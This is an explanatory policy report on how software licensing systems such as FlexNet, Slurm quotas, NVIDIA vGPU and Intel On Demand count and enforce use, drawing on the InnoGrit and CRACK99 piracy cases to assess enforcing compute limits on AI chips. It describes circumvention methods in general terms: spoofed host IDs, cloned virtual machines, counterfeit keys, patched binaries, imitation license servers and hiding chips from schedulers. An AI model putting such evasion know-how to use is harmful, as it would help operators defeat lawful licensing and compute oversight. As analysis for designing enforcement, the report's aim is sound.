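Virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, are a bigger problem because their network addresses and serial numbers are only settings. An administrator who copies a virtual machine may get a second one with the same identity. If both machines run a license server with 50 licenses, each server keeps its own count, and the company can run 100 copies of the program.

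Vendors responded with more identifiers. A composite host ID combines several simple ones, so anyone faking it has to reproduce them all. Revenera's *FlexNet Publisher License Administration Guide*, a newer edition of the manual, lists a built-in composite host ID for Windows and Linux. FlexNet can also read a virtual machine's UUID, which normally changes when someone clones the machine. Vendors can also restrict a license to physical machines.

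Stricter identification causes more failures for legitimate users. FlexNet's trusted storage, an alternative to the license file, stops working if a virtual machine's network address or UUID changes. Flexera says this prevents users from multiplying licenses by cloning machines. But companies also move virtual machines between physical servers for ordinary reasons, so Flexera advises administrators to save the UUID and restore it if it changes. Whoever runs the virtual machine can therefore choose the identifier that is supposed to constrain it.

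A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component in many modern computers, gives a license server an identifier that is harder to copy, because the TPM can hold and use a secret key without revealing it. FlexNet has supported TPM host IDs since version 11.15, but as of the 2023 manual, it supported them only on Windows and only for the machine running the license server. This is little help to the many engineering companies that run their license servers on Linux.

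### Synopsys v. InnoGrit

In January 2017 the chip company InnoGrit licensed design software from Synopsys for use at an address in Shanghai. Synopsys tied its licenses to places as well as machines. According to the complaint, which the lawyer Vondran (2021) quotes in *Synopsis Infringement Letter*, each customer had to provide a physical address and the host ID of its license server. Synopsys assigned the location a site number and put that number and the host ID in the license file.

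A host ID doesn't show where a machine is, so the regional restriction worked only if a single machine had that host ID and stayed in Shanghai.

Synopsys alleged that InnoGrit began using the software in San Jose, California, around May 2017. According to the company, InnoGrit altered identifying information on at least 15 computers there so that they appeared to be the Shanghai license server, then used the software many thousands of times. On this account, Synopsys had issued the license itself, and InnoGrit did not need to alter it.

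Synopsys also accused InnoGrit of using counterfeit licenses. *Synopsys, Inc. v. InnoGrit, Corp*, an October 2019 order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts the allegations. An employee allegedly downloaded a "crack file" from an Iranian website, containing counterfeit keys, instructions and illegal copies of Synopsys programs. InnoGrit put the file on a flash drive, which someone connected to at least seven computers. It also configured a counterfeit key to match one of its machines. Another download, from a Chinese website, included a key generator. An employee put it in a shared folder in July 2018 and generated at least one key. Colleagues in China and Canada used counterfeit keys from the generator. InnoGrit also had a copy of the program Synplify that didn't match the authentic version and seemed to be missing code.

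InnoGrit allegedly attacked the link between license and machine by changing machines to match a real license and by making a false license to match a real machine.

Synopsys sued in April 2019. Judge Lucy Koh refused an immediate restraining order because Synopsys hadn't shown it would suffer irreparable harm without one, but she allowed it to collect evidence early. A forensic investigator's firm then inspected InnoGrit's computers, and on June 26 Koh granted a preliminary injunction. According to a summary on the legal blog internetcases, *DMCA injunction against company accused of importing Iranian cracking tools*, the court found that InnoGrit had manually changed the network addresses of 11 computers in the United States. Synopsys alleged 15. The court also found forensic evidence that InnoGrit had obtained the crack file from Iran and the key generator from China. These were preliminary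 findings about whether Synopsys was likely to win.

InnoGrit asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that authentic license keys had worked as Synopsys intended and that, even if employees had altered the computers, the company had at worst broken a contract. Koh disagreed. Most judges in the district had already held that using a license key without authorization counts as circumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. InnoGrit cited two contrary decisions, but those involved people who had only used or distributed valid keys or passwords. InnoGrit had allegedly changed its machines, which prevented the host ID restriction from working as designed. The court also held that Synopsys could sue over trafficking in the cracking tools without showing that InnoGrit had used them.

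The Act protects copyrighted works, so it probably wouldn't help a regulator whose limit covered an operator's own training code. A compute rule would need its own ban on altering or misreporting machine identifiers. Otherwise an operator could argue, as InnoGrit did, that its entitlement was authentic and the software had accepted it.

### Identifying the chips in a cluster

Under a compute limit, the operator's scheduler would report which machines exist. It draws on configuration files and software on each machine, both of which the operator controls. The operator could leave chips out, report new chips as an older model, or present one large cluster as two small ones. Even an honest count needs a clear definition of an accelerator, because one H100 can be divided into as many as seven virtual accelerators.

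Suppose an operator has an entitlement for 10,000 H200s but owns 12,000, and its scheduler lists only 10,000 of them. The entitlement's signature would still be valid. At 40 percent of peak speed, the 2,000 unlisted chips would perform about 2.5 × 10^25 operations in a year, which is two and a half times the EU's threshold.

A register of chips would give the limit-setter a chip count that didn't come from the operator. It would start from the manufacturer's delivery records and list each accelerator's serial number, owner and site. If the operator reported 10,000 chips but the manufacturer had delivered 12,000, the operator would have to account for the missing 2,000. The register would also show when two data centers claimed the same serial number.

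Keeping the register accurate would take work. If 5 percent of chips failed each year, an operator with 100,000 of them would report about 14 replacements a day, and some chips reported as scrapped might be running elsewhere. The register could list false owners or sites for smuggled chips, and it would omit chips from manufacturers outside the system. Serial numbers, like network addresses, could also be faked if the limit-setter relies on the operator's software to read them.

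A private key inside each chip would fix that last problem. The manufacturer would put the key in the chip and the matching public key in the register. To check a chip, the limit-setter would send it a new random number, which the chip would sign and return. A different chip couldn't produce that signature, even if the operator's software reported the right serial number. Nvidia's data-center chips have had unique keys since the H100, so customers can verify that they are using genuine hardware.

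With such keys, 15 chips could not pass as one, as InnoGrit's computers allegedly passed as a single server. Someone might extract a chip's key but would get only that chip's identity, whereas a counterfeiter who recovered a software vendor's seeds could issue licenses to anyone.

However, a key can prove only that a chip is present, not that the operator has no others. The operator with 12,000 chips could connect only 10,000 of them to the limit-setter, and those would all respond correctly. Software customers need the license server to recognize their machines, but an operator hiding chips would want them to go unrecognized. Unless the chips required a license to work, the limit-setter would have to find the hidden ones through delivery records and inspections.

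Keys provide only rough evidence of location. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within about 200 kilometers. That would distinguish San Jose from Shanghai, but not two data centers in the same city. It also wouldn't reveal whether those data centers were working as one cluster, which matters under the American export rule. To find that out, the limit-setter would need trustworthy records from the network equipment, or an inspector to trace the cables.

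## Counting use and refusing it at run time

A signed entitlement has no effect until some program compares it with actual use. A license server does this when each copy of the software starts, then exchanges messages with that copy while it runs. This method works well for software that engineers use at their desks, but it needs changes for a month-long training run.

### A checkout, step by step

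Suppose an engineer opens the crash simulator, for which the company has 50 floating licenses. The program's request for one of them is called a checkout. IBM's *How FlexNet floating licenses work* and Flexera's *Background Information about Concurrent Licensing* describe the sequence:

1. The program reads the license server's name and port from a setting on the engineer's computer.
2. It contacts the license server manager at that address.
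3. The license server manager passes the request to the vendor daemon.
4. The vendor daemon compares the number of licenses in use with the number in the license file.
5. If a license is free, the daemon grants it and the program opens. If not, the daemon refuses and the program displays an error.
6. When the engineer closes the program, it sends a message and the daemon puts the license back in the pool.

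The customer controls the setting in the first step and could use it to point the program to a substitute server. The setting can list several servers, which the program tries in order. According to Flexera, a typical checkout uses less than a kilobyte of data, so even a very large cluster could run frequent checks.

### Heartbeats and crashes

A program that crashes can't send the message in the last step. nihalkumar asked on Revenera's user forum how the license server still noticed a crash (*Check-in in case of crash or force shut down*). nihalkumar's company had turned off heartbeats, the periodic messages that the program and license server exchange to confirm that both are still running. Another user explained that each program keeps a network connection open to the server. A crash closes it, and the server usually frees the license at once.

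Heartbeats cover the rarer case in which the network fails and the connection never closes properly. They also let the program detect that the server has gone. By default, a FlexNet program exits after five unanswered heartbeats in a row, though vendors can change this.

Waiting times vary widely. The table is based on Revenera's *best practice guide for client and server communication fnp*, support pages from Ansys and IBM, and Abaqus' *What if the job or session loses contact*. Ansys and Abaqus are both used for engineering simulation.

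| Situation | Wait | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| FlexNet program tries to reach a license server | 3 seconds | The attempt fails |
| FlexNet vendor daemon loses the license server manager | 300 seconds | The daemon exits |
| Ansys optical-design program loses the license server | 60 minutes | The program becomes read-only |
| Ansys license server stops hearing from a program | 2 to 3 hours | The server frees the license |
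| User leaves an IBM Rational program idle | 2 hours, or 30 minutes with an update | The server frees the license |
| Abaqus simulation loses the license server | Unlimited, unless the user sets a time of at least 60 minutes | The simulation stays paused until contact returns |

The server's long waits annoy customers. A program that reconnects after a network failure takes out a new license while the server is still holding the old one, so one engineer uses two. Revenera's *Additional license consumed on client reconnection* calls this a "known design limitation". The vendor can shorten the server's wait to, for example, 300 seconds.

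But the server has to wait longer than the program does. If a program keeps working for an hour after losing contact and the server frees its license after five minutes, a second engineer can take the license, and two copies will run on it for up to 55 minutes. Another forum user, vasilis.poiklis, considered cutting the server's wait from two hours to seven minutes. The user estimated that the program would take two to four minutes to notice the failure and five more to try to reconnect. That adds up to as much as nine minutes, so the server could free a license up to two minutes too early.

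A limit on AI chips would have the same problem. The limit-setter should not let an operator reassign a chip's place in the count until the old job has certainly stopped. Operators would also need a way to release places by hand after failures, as customers do with what Ansys calls "stuck" licenses, but the limit-setter would want proof that the chips were idle.

### Borrowing, overdraft and grace periods

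Borrowing lets an engineer take a license away on a laptop. The default loan in FlexNet is 168 hours, and the customer can shorten it or exclude some licenses from borrowing. Borrowing doesn't increase the permitted use, because the license server still counts borrowed licenses. If engineers borrow ten of the 50, the office has 40 left. However, only the borrowing machine can return a license early, so neither the vendor nor the license server can stop its use before the loan expires.

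That would be a large concession for a compute limit. An operator that borrowed an entitlement for 10,000 chips could run them for 1.68 million accelerator-hours before contacting the limit-setter again.

An overdraft lets a customer run more copies than it has bought. The vendor writes the number of additional licenses into the signed entry, so a customer with 50 licenses and an overdraft of five can run 55 copies. The customer can reduce the overdraft but not increase it, and Revenera's reporting tool shows when use has exceeded the purchased number. Unless using the overdraft carried a fee or penalty, AI operators would probably treat it as part of their allowance, so a limit of 10,000 chips with a 10 percent overdraft would become a limit of 11,000.

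A grace period, such as the hour Ansys allows, adds no use beyond the count as long as the server reserves the license throughout, but a restart can break this condition. Revenera acknowledges that FlexNet's license server loses its record of all checkouts when it restarts. If 50 new users reached the restarted server before the 50 existing users reconnected, 100 copies could run until the existing users' grace periods ended. With an hour's grace, the company would get up to 50 extra hours of use, or up to 10,000 accelerator-hours if the server licensed 10,000 chips instead of 50 copies.

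### When license servers lose contact with each other

A company that depends on one license server can't start any licensed programs when that server fails. A second server is the obvious remedy, but the two servers then have to share one count of the licenses in use.

Suppose a company has 100 licenses and gives each of its two servers the full count. While the servers are in contact, each can subtract the licenses the other has granted. If the link between them breaks, each can count only its own users. Each can then grant 100 licenses, so the company can run 200 copies even though neither server has malfunctioned and every user has a valid license.

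FlexNet offers two ways to avoid this. The simpler one splits the licenses between servers, for instance 50 in Chicago and 50 in Tokyo. The total in use can't exceed 100, but if Chicago's server fails, its 50 licenses are unavailable until it recovers. A program may also be refused a license while the other server has some free. By default, once a program has taken one license from Chicago, it must get any others there too.

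The other method uses three servers, of which at least two must be running and in contact. Only one of them, the master, grants licenses. If the link breaks, at most one side can contain two servers, so only that side can keep granting. The isolated server shuts down its vendor daemon once it has waited too long for a heartbeat:

timeout = 3 × interval + (interval − 1)

With the default interval of 20 seconds, the timeout is 79 seconds. An isolated master might still grant licenses during that time.

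| Arrangement for 100 licenses | Most that can be in use if the link breaks | Available if one server fails |
|---|---|---|
| Two servers with the full count each | 200 | 100 |
| Two servers with 50 each | 100 | 50 |
| Three servers, two of which must be in contact | 100, apart from the first 79 seconds | 100 |

An AI company with data centers on two continents would face this choice if one entitlement covered both. Splitting the entitlement would probably suit it best, because chips don't move between sites the way engineers' requests do. The company could ask the limit-setter to change the split every few months. A group of three servers makes more sense inside one data center, where the links are short and the failure of a single license server would otherwise idle the whole cluster.

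### How Slurm counts licenses

The scheduler Slurm assigns jobs to machines and can also hold a job until a software license is free. An administrator tells Slurm that the cluster has, say, 30 licenses for a program, and each job declares how many it needs.

Slurm's license count is separate from the license server's. In *slurm and matlab license server*, a support request from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, Broadley (2021) described running a job that requested a MATLAB license. Slurm started the job, but the license server showed no checkout. A support engineer at SchedMD, Slurm's developer, replied that Slurm can't read usage from an outside license server or report usage to one. It only tracks the number the administrator has entered.

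Administrators can reduce the gap with a script that regularly copies the license server's count into Slurm's database. In an example from Slurm's *Licenses Guide*, a company has 100 licenses and allots 80 to a cluster, leaving 20 for everyone else. The license server reports 30 in use, but the cluster hasn't started any jobs that need one, so outsiders are using at least ten more than their share. The guide describes those ten as having "gone rogue", and Slurm schedules only 70 of the cluster's 80 until outside use falls.

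Even with such a script, the counts drift apart. Schrödinger's *Configuring Remote License Checking*, written for users of the company's molecular-simulation software, gives several reasons:

- Someone may take a license between two readings, so Slurm starts a job that then fails to get one.
- Some licenses cover a suite of programs. A checkout of one program reduces what is available for the others, but Slurm's numbers for them don't change.
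- The script can't distinguish a checkout by a Slurm job from one by a program that a user started directly on the same machine.

The last of these matters most for compute limits. A scheduler counts the jobs that people submit to it. If someone with access to a machine starts a training job without the scheduler, the job uses the chips but the scheduler doesn't count it.

For software licenses, drift causes inconvenience but seldom excess use, because the license server checks each request against the limit. An example in Schrödinger's *Configuring the Slurm License Sensor* gives each of two clusters access to all of the same 100 licenses. Their schedulers could together start jobs that need 200 licenses, but the license server would refuse the 101st checkout. A compute limit enforced only by schedulers would have no second count to catch the error.

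### Slurm's caps on chip time

Slurm can also cap the use of processors and AI chips directly. SchedMD's *Resource Limits* describes a cap on the number of chips a group of users may occupy at once and another on the total minutes they may use. These caps resemble the two kinds of compute limit, so in principle a regulator could ask operators to configure software they already have.

The details make this less promising. Slurm doesn't enforce these caps unless the administrator turns enforcement on. Even then, a job that runs under a usage factor of zero adds nothing to the total. Limits on particular chip models also have a gap. If a user limited to one Tesla, an older Nvidia chip, asks for two chips without naming a model, Slurm may assign two Teslas. SchedMD calls this a design limitation and suggests a short script that rejects such requests.

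The cap on total minutes is also not a lifetime cap by design. Its main purpose is to share a cluster fairly, so Slurm gradually discounts past use according to a half-life that the administrator sets. Suppose the half-life is seven days and 10,000 chips run continuously. The recorded total rises toward a ceiling:

ceiling = chips × half-life ÷ ln 2 = 10,000 × 168 hours ÷ 0.693 ≈ 2.4 million accelerator-hours

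A cap of 2.5 million accelerator-hours would therefore never stop these chips, even though they would use 87.6 million in a year. To enforce a lifetime total, the administrator has to turn off the discounting and the periodic resets.

The operator controls all of these settings. An administrator can raise a cap with a single command that takes effect immediately. In FlexNet, by contrast, the vendor's signature protects the count. A scheduler could enforce a regulator's limit in the same way only if someone changed it to read the limit from a signed entitlement.

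The caps are more useful when the limit applies to the operator's customers. A cloud provider's customers can't change its settings, so a provider that wants to comply can hold each of them to a quota. But the provider may not know in advance how much a customer will use. López García, Fernández-del-Castillo and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Resource provisioning in Science Clouds* that jobs on a traditional cluster have a time limit, while a rented virtual machine runs for as long as the customer wants. A provider would have to add an end date to each rental or stop machines when the quota ran out.

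### A training run of several weeks

At 40 percent of peak speed, 10,000 H200s need about 29 days, or 7 million accelerator-hours, to perform 10^25 operations. If a scheduler checks the limit only when a job starts, one decision may cover the whole month.

Suppose the limit falls from 10,000 chips to 8,000 at the end of the third day. Slurm applies lower limits to new jobs but doesn't cancel running jobs. The training job would keep the extra 2,000 chips for 26 more days and use about 1.25 million accelerator-hours above the new limit.

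Shorter jobs would fix most of this. Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model from which training can resume. They could divide the run into 24-hour jobs, each starting from the last checkpoint. The new limit would then apply within a day, and the excess would be at most 48,000 accelerator-hours. The developer would have to do some engineering work to adapt the run to 8,000 chips, but it would keep its progress.

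Splitting a training run into daily jobs also helps enforce a cap on total use. With a cap of 6 million accelerator-hours, Slurm would let a single long job run for 25 days, then kill it and every other job in the group that used the same kind of chip, and the developer would lose the work since the last checkpoint. Slurm's "safe" setting starts a job only if the remaining allowance covers its full time limit. It would start 25 daily jobs of 240,000 accelerator-hours each, which add up to exactly the cap, and refuse the next, so no work would be lost.

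Under Slurm's safe setting, the scheduler won't kill a job that has started, even if someone lowers the cap later. A limit-setter can tolerate that when jobs last a day but not when they last a month, so a compute rule that relied on schedulers should set a maximum job length.

### Failing open or failing closed

A system fails open if work continues when the license server is unreachable, and fails closed if work stops. Licensed software does both. According to Flexera, if the vendor daemon stops, all users lose their licenses but their programs don't suddenly quit. An Ansys simulation in progress stops with an error after several failed attempts to reconnect. Abaqus also fails closed, but it pauses the job and preserves the work.

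Failing closed costs an AI operator money. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, a round figure that may be higher or lower in real contracts, stopping 10,000 chips costs $30,000 an hour, or $720,000 a day. If the job stops without saving and the last checkpoint is half an hour old, repeating the lost work costs another $15,000.

If the system fails open, the limit-setter loses control over the same amount of computing. In an hour, the 10,000 chips perform about 1.4 × 10^22 operations, or 0.14 percent of a run of 10^25 operations. The $30,000 is also 0.14 percent of the run's rental cost of about $21 million. A short outage therefore matters little to either side, and stopping a large training run because of a one-minute network fault would make little sense.

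False alarms could still interrupt a large run repeatedly, because its chips depend on one another and one stopped machine usually stalls the rest. A run on 10,000 chips, at eight per machine, uses 1,250 machines. If each machine had a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of wrongly losing its permission, the run would stall three to four times in 29 days on average. One check for the whole run, with a grace period, would be more practical than a separate hard stop on every machine.

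Failing open indefinitely would be a mistake, however, because an operator could disconnect the cluster, blame the network and finish the run. A grace period that restarts after each reconnection is nearly as weak, since an operator with an hour's grace could stay disconnected for 60 of every 61 minutes.

The limit-setter could instead allow a total time out of contact, such as 24 hours per quarter, and require the job to save its work and pause after that. An operator that used the whole allowance during one run would get 240,000 unsupervised accelerator-hours, about 3.4 percent of the run. The limit-setter would also need reliable servers, because operators would reasonably object if its outages interrupted their jobs.

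### Records and clocks

After a restart, a license server can rebuild its count of simultaneous users, because the programs still running reconnect. It can't rebuild a cumulative total of use this way, because finished jobs don't reconnect.

Suppose an operator is allowed to use 7 million accelerator-hours and has used 5 million when the license server restarts. If the count returns to zero, the operator can use another 7 million, for a total of 12 million. The logs may not be enough to recover the correct count, because FlexNet overwrites its report log each time the vendor daemon starts unless the administrator has put a plus sign before the file's name in the options file. In a group of three servers, each master writes to its own log, so reconstructing the total may require logs from two machines.

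Slurm keeps its usage records in a database, so they survive a restart. But the operator runs the database, so an administrator could edit the total or restore last month's backup. To prevent this, the limit-setter could keep its own copy, require each heartbeat to include the latest total, and reject any total lower than the previous one. For periods without contact, the operator's machine could use a hardware counter that can increase but never decrease, such as those in many Trusted Platform Modules.

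An accelerator-hour meter also needs an accurate clock, since it multiplies the number of chips by the time they were in use. If the operator's clock ran 10 percent slow, the meter would record a run of 7 million accelerator-hours as 6.3 million. An operator could also keep using an expired entitlement by setting the clock back.

License borrowing has a version of this problem. Flexera advertises that borrowing doesn't require the license server and the borrowing machine to synchronize their clocks. But if a laptop's clock is a week behind when the loan ends, the program could presumably run for another week after the server has returned the license to the pool. Another engineer could then take that license, and two people would be using it at once.

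To enforce a compute limit, the operator's machine could get the time from the limit-setter. With each heartbeat, the machine would send a new random number, and the limit-setter would return a signed message containing that number and the current time. The operator couldn't reuse an old reply, because it would contain the wrong number. The machine would still depend on its own clock between heartbeats, but a heartbeat every ten minutes would let the limit-setter correct any error within about that time. The error could grow during a longer outage, so the limit-setter should use its own clock to measure how long the operator has been out of contact.

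## Keeping the operator from removing the check

A license server can refuse the 51st engineer only because the crash simulator requests a license at startup and closes if it doesn't get one. The simulator runs on the customer's machine. A customer who can modify it, or point it to a different server, can use it without a license while the real license server keeps an accurate count of everyone else.

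### Altered programs and imitation servers

A licensed program compares the license server's reply with the required reply, then continues or exits. An attacker can alter the program so that it continues whatever the reply. Vendors make this harder by repeating the comparison in many places, disguising it, and adding code that detects changes to the rest of the program. These measures slow an attacker down, but the attacker has a complete copy of the program to study and can test each attempt by running it.

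An attacker can leave the program unaltered and run an imitation server that grants every request. A vendor can respond by having the real server sign each reply together with a new random number from the program, which an imitator can't do without the private key. This works well if the vendor runs the license server, but poorly if the customer does, because the private key is then on the customer's machine. In either case, the attacker can still alter the program.

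A stronger defense is to keep something the program needs on the vendor's server. If that server calculates part of the crash simulation, an imitation server has to do the same calculation correctly, and a program that skips the request gives wrong answers.

Once one person removes the check from a program, anyone can copy the altered file. Suppose an expert needs 400 hours, at $50 an hour, to alter a program that costs $38,000. A single company would save only $18,000 and take on a legal risk, but if 400 users share the altered copy, the work costs $50 each. Counterfeit keys spread the same way. The vendor can fix the weakness in the next version, but the old version still runs, and for software such as a crash simulator, last year's version is good enough for most purposes.

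### The CRACK99 case

In December 2009, agents of Homeland Security Investigations, a US federal agency, identified the website crack99.com, which advertised thousands of programs at a fraction of their retail price. Its operator, Xiang Li of Chengdu, China, made over 700 sales to more than 400 customers between April 2008 and June 2011, according to *Chinese Citizen Sentenced To 12 Years In Prison For Cyber-Theft And Piracy*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Delaware. The customers lived in at least 28 US states and over 60 foreign countries. The programs came from about 200 American vendors and included software for aerospace design, mining and simulating explosions.

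Chinese and Russian crackers, not Li, disabled the license checks. They were loosely organized into "fan groups" and posted the cracked programs on web forums. Middlemen such as Li collected the programs, advertised them, and guided buyers through installation. Prosecutors said that without this help, cracked industrial software often doesn't work. ICE's *Chinese national sentenced to 12 years in prison for cyber theft* describes a November 2008 email exchange in which Li offered to obtain a cracked version of one program for $1,000. When the customer asked who would do the work, Li replied that Chinese experts would and that he could not reveal more.

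Cracking programs from 200 vendors probably took fewer than 200 separate breakthroughs. Many engineering vendors used the same few license managers, so a cracker who had defeated one program could reuse much of that knowledge on the next.

More than a third of the illegal purchases came from individuals in the United States, some of them in sensitive jobs. Cosburn Wedderburn, an electronics engineer at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, bought 12 cracked programs worth more than $1.2 million at retail. He uploaded them to a NASA network and used them on a side contract for the Chinese company Huawei. Wronald Best was "Chief Scientist" at MPD, a Kentucky contractor that supplied the military and police. He used cracked programs to design parts for Patriot missiles and for the helicopters that carry the president.

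Best also used his position to obtain trial licenses, which he passed on for cracking, according to the same office's *Chief Scientist Of Government Contractor Sentenced To One Year In Prison*. He told the pirates how to disable the security devices in certain programs. A vendor that checks its customers carefully can still lose control of its software through one employee of an approved customer. A compute limit would have the same weakness, because any cooperative operator could give someone else a copy of the limiting software to study.

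Undercover agents bought software from Li for about 18 months, then persuaded him to travel to Saipan, a Pacific island under US jurisdiction, to discuss a partnership. They arrested him there on June 7, 2011. He pleaded guilty in January 2013 and faced up to 25 years in prison, according to the office's *Chinese Citizen Pleads Guilty To $100 Million Internet Software Piracy Conspiracy*. That June, a judge in Wilmington sentenced him to 12 years. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese businessman gets 12 years for hacking* (2013) described him as probably the first cybercriminal the United States had prosecuted for crimes committed in China.

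Prosecutors valued the software at more than $100 million at retail. The Christian Science Monitor's *Chinese businessman pleads guilty to $100 million in software piracy* reported that Li told the judge he disputed this figure, and that his lawyer planned to present another estimate at sentencing. Prosecutors still used their figure when they announced the sentence.

The $100 million figure is plausible as a sum of list prices, at an average of about $143,000 per sale. An ICE official called it lost revenue, but it almost certainly overstates the harm to the vendors. Best paid just over $6,000 for more than 60 programs with a retail value of $2.3 million, or roughly $100 each for programs with an average retail price of about $38,000. Few people who pay $100 for a program would have paid $38,000. Even if Li had charged $1,000 for every sale, he would have taken in only about $700,000.

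A regulator can't discount the harm in this way. A student who would never have bought the crash simulator costs its vendor nothing by using a cracked copy, but when an operator exceeds a compute limit, the excess computing is itself the harm. Li's customers also included people in embargoed Middle Eastern countries. One of the vendors told ICE that its license agreements were a key part of its compliance with US export controls, so the license checks that Li sold ways around were already helping to enforce a government restriction.

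The case also makes enforcement look somewhat more effective than it is. Agents found Li because he had to advertise. The government's announcements name Li and two of his customers but none of the crackers. A company that can run 10,000 AI chips already employs people who can modify a scheduler, and it wouldn't need a public website to find a modified copy.

### What obfuscation can hide

Obfuscation means scrambling a program so that it still works but people can't understand it. In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues defined the ideal version, in which anyone who has the scrambled code learns nothing from it beyond what they could learn by giving the program inputs and reading its outputs. A license check inside such a program would be safe because nobody could find it or remove it.

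They proved that no method can do this for every program. Their proof uses a program that no scrambling can protect. Choose two long secret numbers, a and b, and write a program with two parts:

- C(x) returns b if x = a, and 0 otherwise.
- D(P) takes another program, P, and runs it on a. It returns 1 if the result is b, and 0 otherwise.

Someone who can only try inputs will get nothing but zeros unless they guess the secret value a, which is practically impossible. If they have the code, they can give C to D as its input, and D will return 1 however scrambled both are. This shows that the two parts share the same secrets, which they had no practical way to learn by trying inputs. The designer can change what D returns so that the code reveals a whole secret key.

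This program is contrived, and the proof doesn't show that every useful program resists obfuscation. Cryptographers can hide some simple functions, such as a password check, under reasonable assumptions. They have also developed a weaker kind of obfuscation that works for all programs. It guarantees only that if two programs of the same size do the same thing, nobody can tell which one a scrambled version came from. Known methods are far too slow for a crash simulator. Vendors therefore rely on practical obfuscation, which delays attackers but comes with no proof of how long the delay will last.

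Even a perfectly obfuscated program would rely on the customer's machine for the host ID and the date. A customer can change the machine's network address, as InnoGrit allegedly did, without understanding the program.

### A chip will run under any scheduler

A software vendor can put the license check inside the program the customer wants, so an attacker has to remove it without damaging the rest of the program. An AI operator wants arithmetic from its chips, and a scheduler only assigns jobs to those chips, so the operator could remove a check from the scheduler without losing the arithmetic.

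Even if a regulator required a modified version of the Slurm scheduler that enforced a signed entitlement, an operator with undeclared chips could run them under ordinary Slurm, which anyone can download for free. The operator would need only an administrator who can install standard software, not the cracker that a software pirate needs. Obfuscating the modified version wouldn't help, because the operator would have no reason to inspect or alter it.

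A limit in the scheduler therefore works only if the operator agrees to it. To enforce a limit on an operator who doesn't agree, the limit-setter needs to put the check in something the chip can't work without.

The check could go in the driver, the software through which a computer's operating system controls the chip. But the driver runs on the operator's machine, and NVIDIA publishes the source code for part of its Linux driver, so anyone could remove a check from that part. Firmware, the software that a chip loads to run itself, is harder to replace because the chip can reject any version without the manufacturer's signature. A check could also be built into the chip's circuits, which nobody can change by installing software. Checks in firmware are harder to bypass than checks in the driver, and checks in the circuits are harder still, but they also take the limit-setter longer to deploy.

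### Where vendors and researchers have put the check

Software vendors have moved the check into separate devices or onto their own servers. Chip companies have put it in drivers and processors. For AI chips, Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes putting it in firmware, under a scheme called offline licensing.

| Place for the check | Who holds the secret | What the operator can still change | Stage in late 2026 |
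|---|---|---|---|
| Dongle | The device, which the customer has | The program that contacts the device | In use for decades |
| Vendor-hosted license server | Vendor | The program that contacts the server | In wide use |
| NVIDIA's virtual-GPU licensing | NVIDIA, which issues the licenses | The machine that runs the driver; sometimes the license server | In use |
| Intel On Demand | Intel, which signs activations; each processor has its own key for signing reports | Whether and when to send Intel the meter reading | Apparently abandoned |
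| Petrie's offline licensing | Regulator, for licenses; chipmaker, for firmware | The chip itself, by physical attack | Design only |

### Dongles and vendor-hosted license servers

The simplest dongles held a fixed code, so anyone who recorded the code could imitate the device in software. Better ones contain a secret key and use it to answer a new random number each time, which defeats a simple recording. But an altered program can still ignore the dongle. Some vendors therefore run part of the program's calculation on the dongle, which gives the customer a reason to keep it connected.

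That last step wouldn't work for AI training. A small device can calculate a few values that a crash simulator needs, but it can't do a meaningful share of an AI chip's work. An operator could bypass a dongle attached to a scheduler, since the chips would run without either.

A vendor-hosted license server keeps the count, the log and the clock out of the customer's reach. A regulator that ran the license server for a compute limit would get the same protection, but the server would not limit chips that never contact it.

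Vendors can go further and run the entire program on their own machines, so that customers have nothing to crack. The equivalent for AI chips is to rent out computing time instead of selling the hardware. A customer in another country could then use the chips without being able to alter them. But the cloud provider could still alter them, so whoever sets the limit would have to trust or inspect the provider.

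### NVIDIA's virtual-GPU licensing

NVIDIA already sells software that slows its chips when they have no license. The software divides a graphics processor (GPU) among several virtual machines, mostly for office desktops and engineering graphics. Each virtual machine takes a license from a server when it starts and returns it when it shuts down. Customers can use a license service hosted by NVIDIA or run their own.

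According to NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, written for version 16 of the software, a machine without a license starts at full capability and then loses it in two stages:

| Time since the machine started | Graphics | CUDA, NVIDIA's system for general computing |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 minutes | Full speed | Full speed |
| From 20 minutes | At most 15 frames per second | Slower |
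| From 24 hours | At most 3 frames per second | Stops working |

NVIDIA used to be stricter. Its *GRID Licensing User Guide*, for an older generation of chips, describes a limit of three frames per second from the start until the machine gets a license. The newer rule disrupts a company less when its license server is down for ten minutes. A compute limit could be just as gradual, but it would have to measure the grace period across restarts, since AI jobs can resume from checkpoints.

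NVIDIA also relies on contracts to enforce much of its licensing. For some uses, including ordinary office programs on a physical GPU, the software doesn't check for a license at all, and NVIDIA's status command reports the product as licensed without one. With one type of virtual GPU, the customer owes a license for every simultaneous user, but the software enforces only one. If 25 people share such a machine, the other 24 licenses depend on the customer's honesty. NVIDIA can tolerate this, as FlexNet vendors tolerate overdrafts, because its customers are mostly companies that want support and future products. A regulator couldn't assume that an operator trying to hide a training run has a similar reason to comply.

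The system is still in use, and NVIDIA last updated its licensing documentation in November 2026. The documentation lists familiar faults, such as licenses that stay checked out after someone cuts the power to a virtual machine.

NVIDIA's virtual GPU driver can disable AI-related computing when a license is missing, which is a useful precedent for compute limits. But companies that train large models usually run them directly on the chips and don't need virtual GPUs. NVIDIA would have to extend the check to its ordinary data-center driver, and an operator with full control of the machine could then try to alter that driver.

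### Intel On Demand

Intel put its check in the processor. It sold some server processors with special-purpose circuits, such as those for compressing or analyzing data, switched off. Customers could pay once to switch a circuit on permanently or pay according to use. To switch it on, the customer loaded a file from Intel into the processor. The processor checked that the file was authentic before changing its own settings, so altering the operating system couldn't unlock the circuit.

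The processor also had a meter. Intel's documentation describes a record containing the processor's serial number, a counter for each paid feature, and a master counter that tracks how long the processor has been on and can only increase. By default the counters advance once a second, and at 32 bits each they would take 136 years to overflow. The processor could sign a digital fingerprint of this record, so Intel could tell whether the customer had edited the record after it left the processor.

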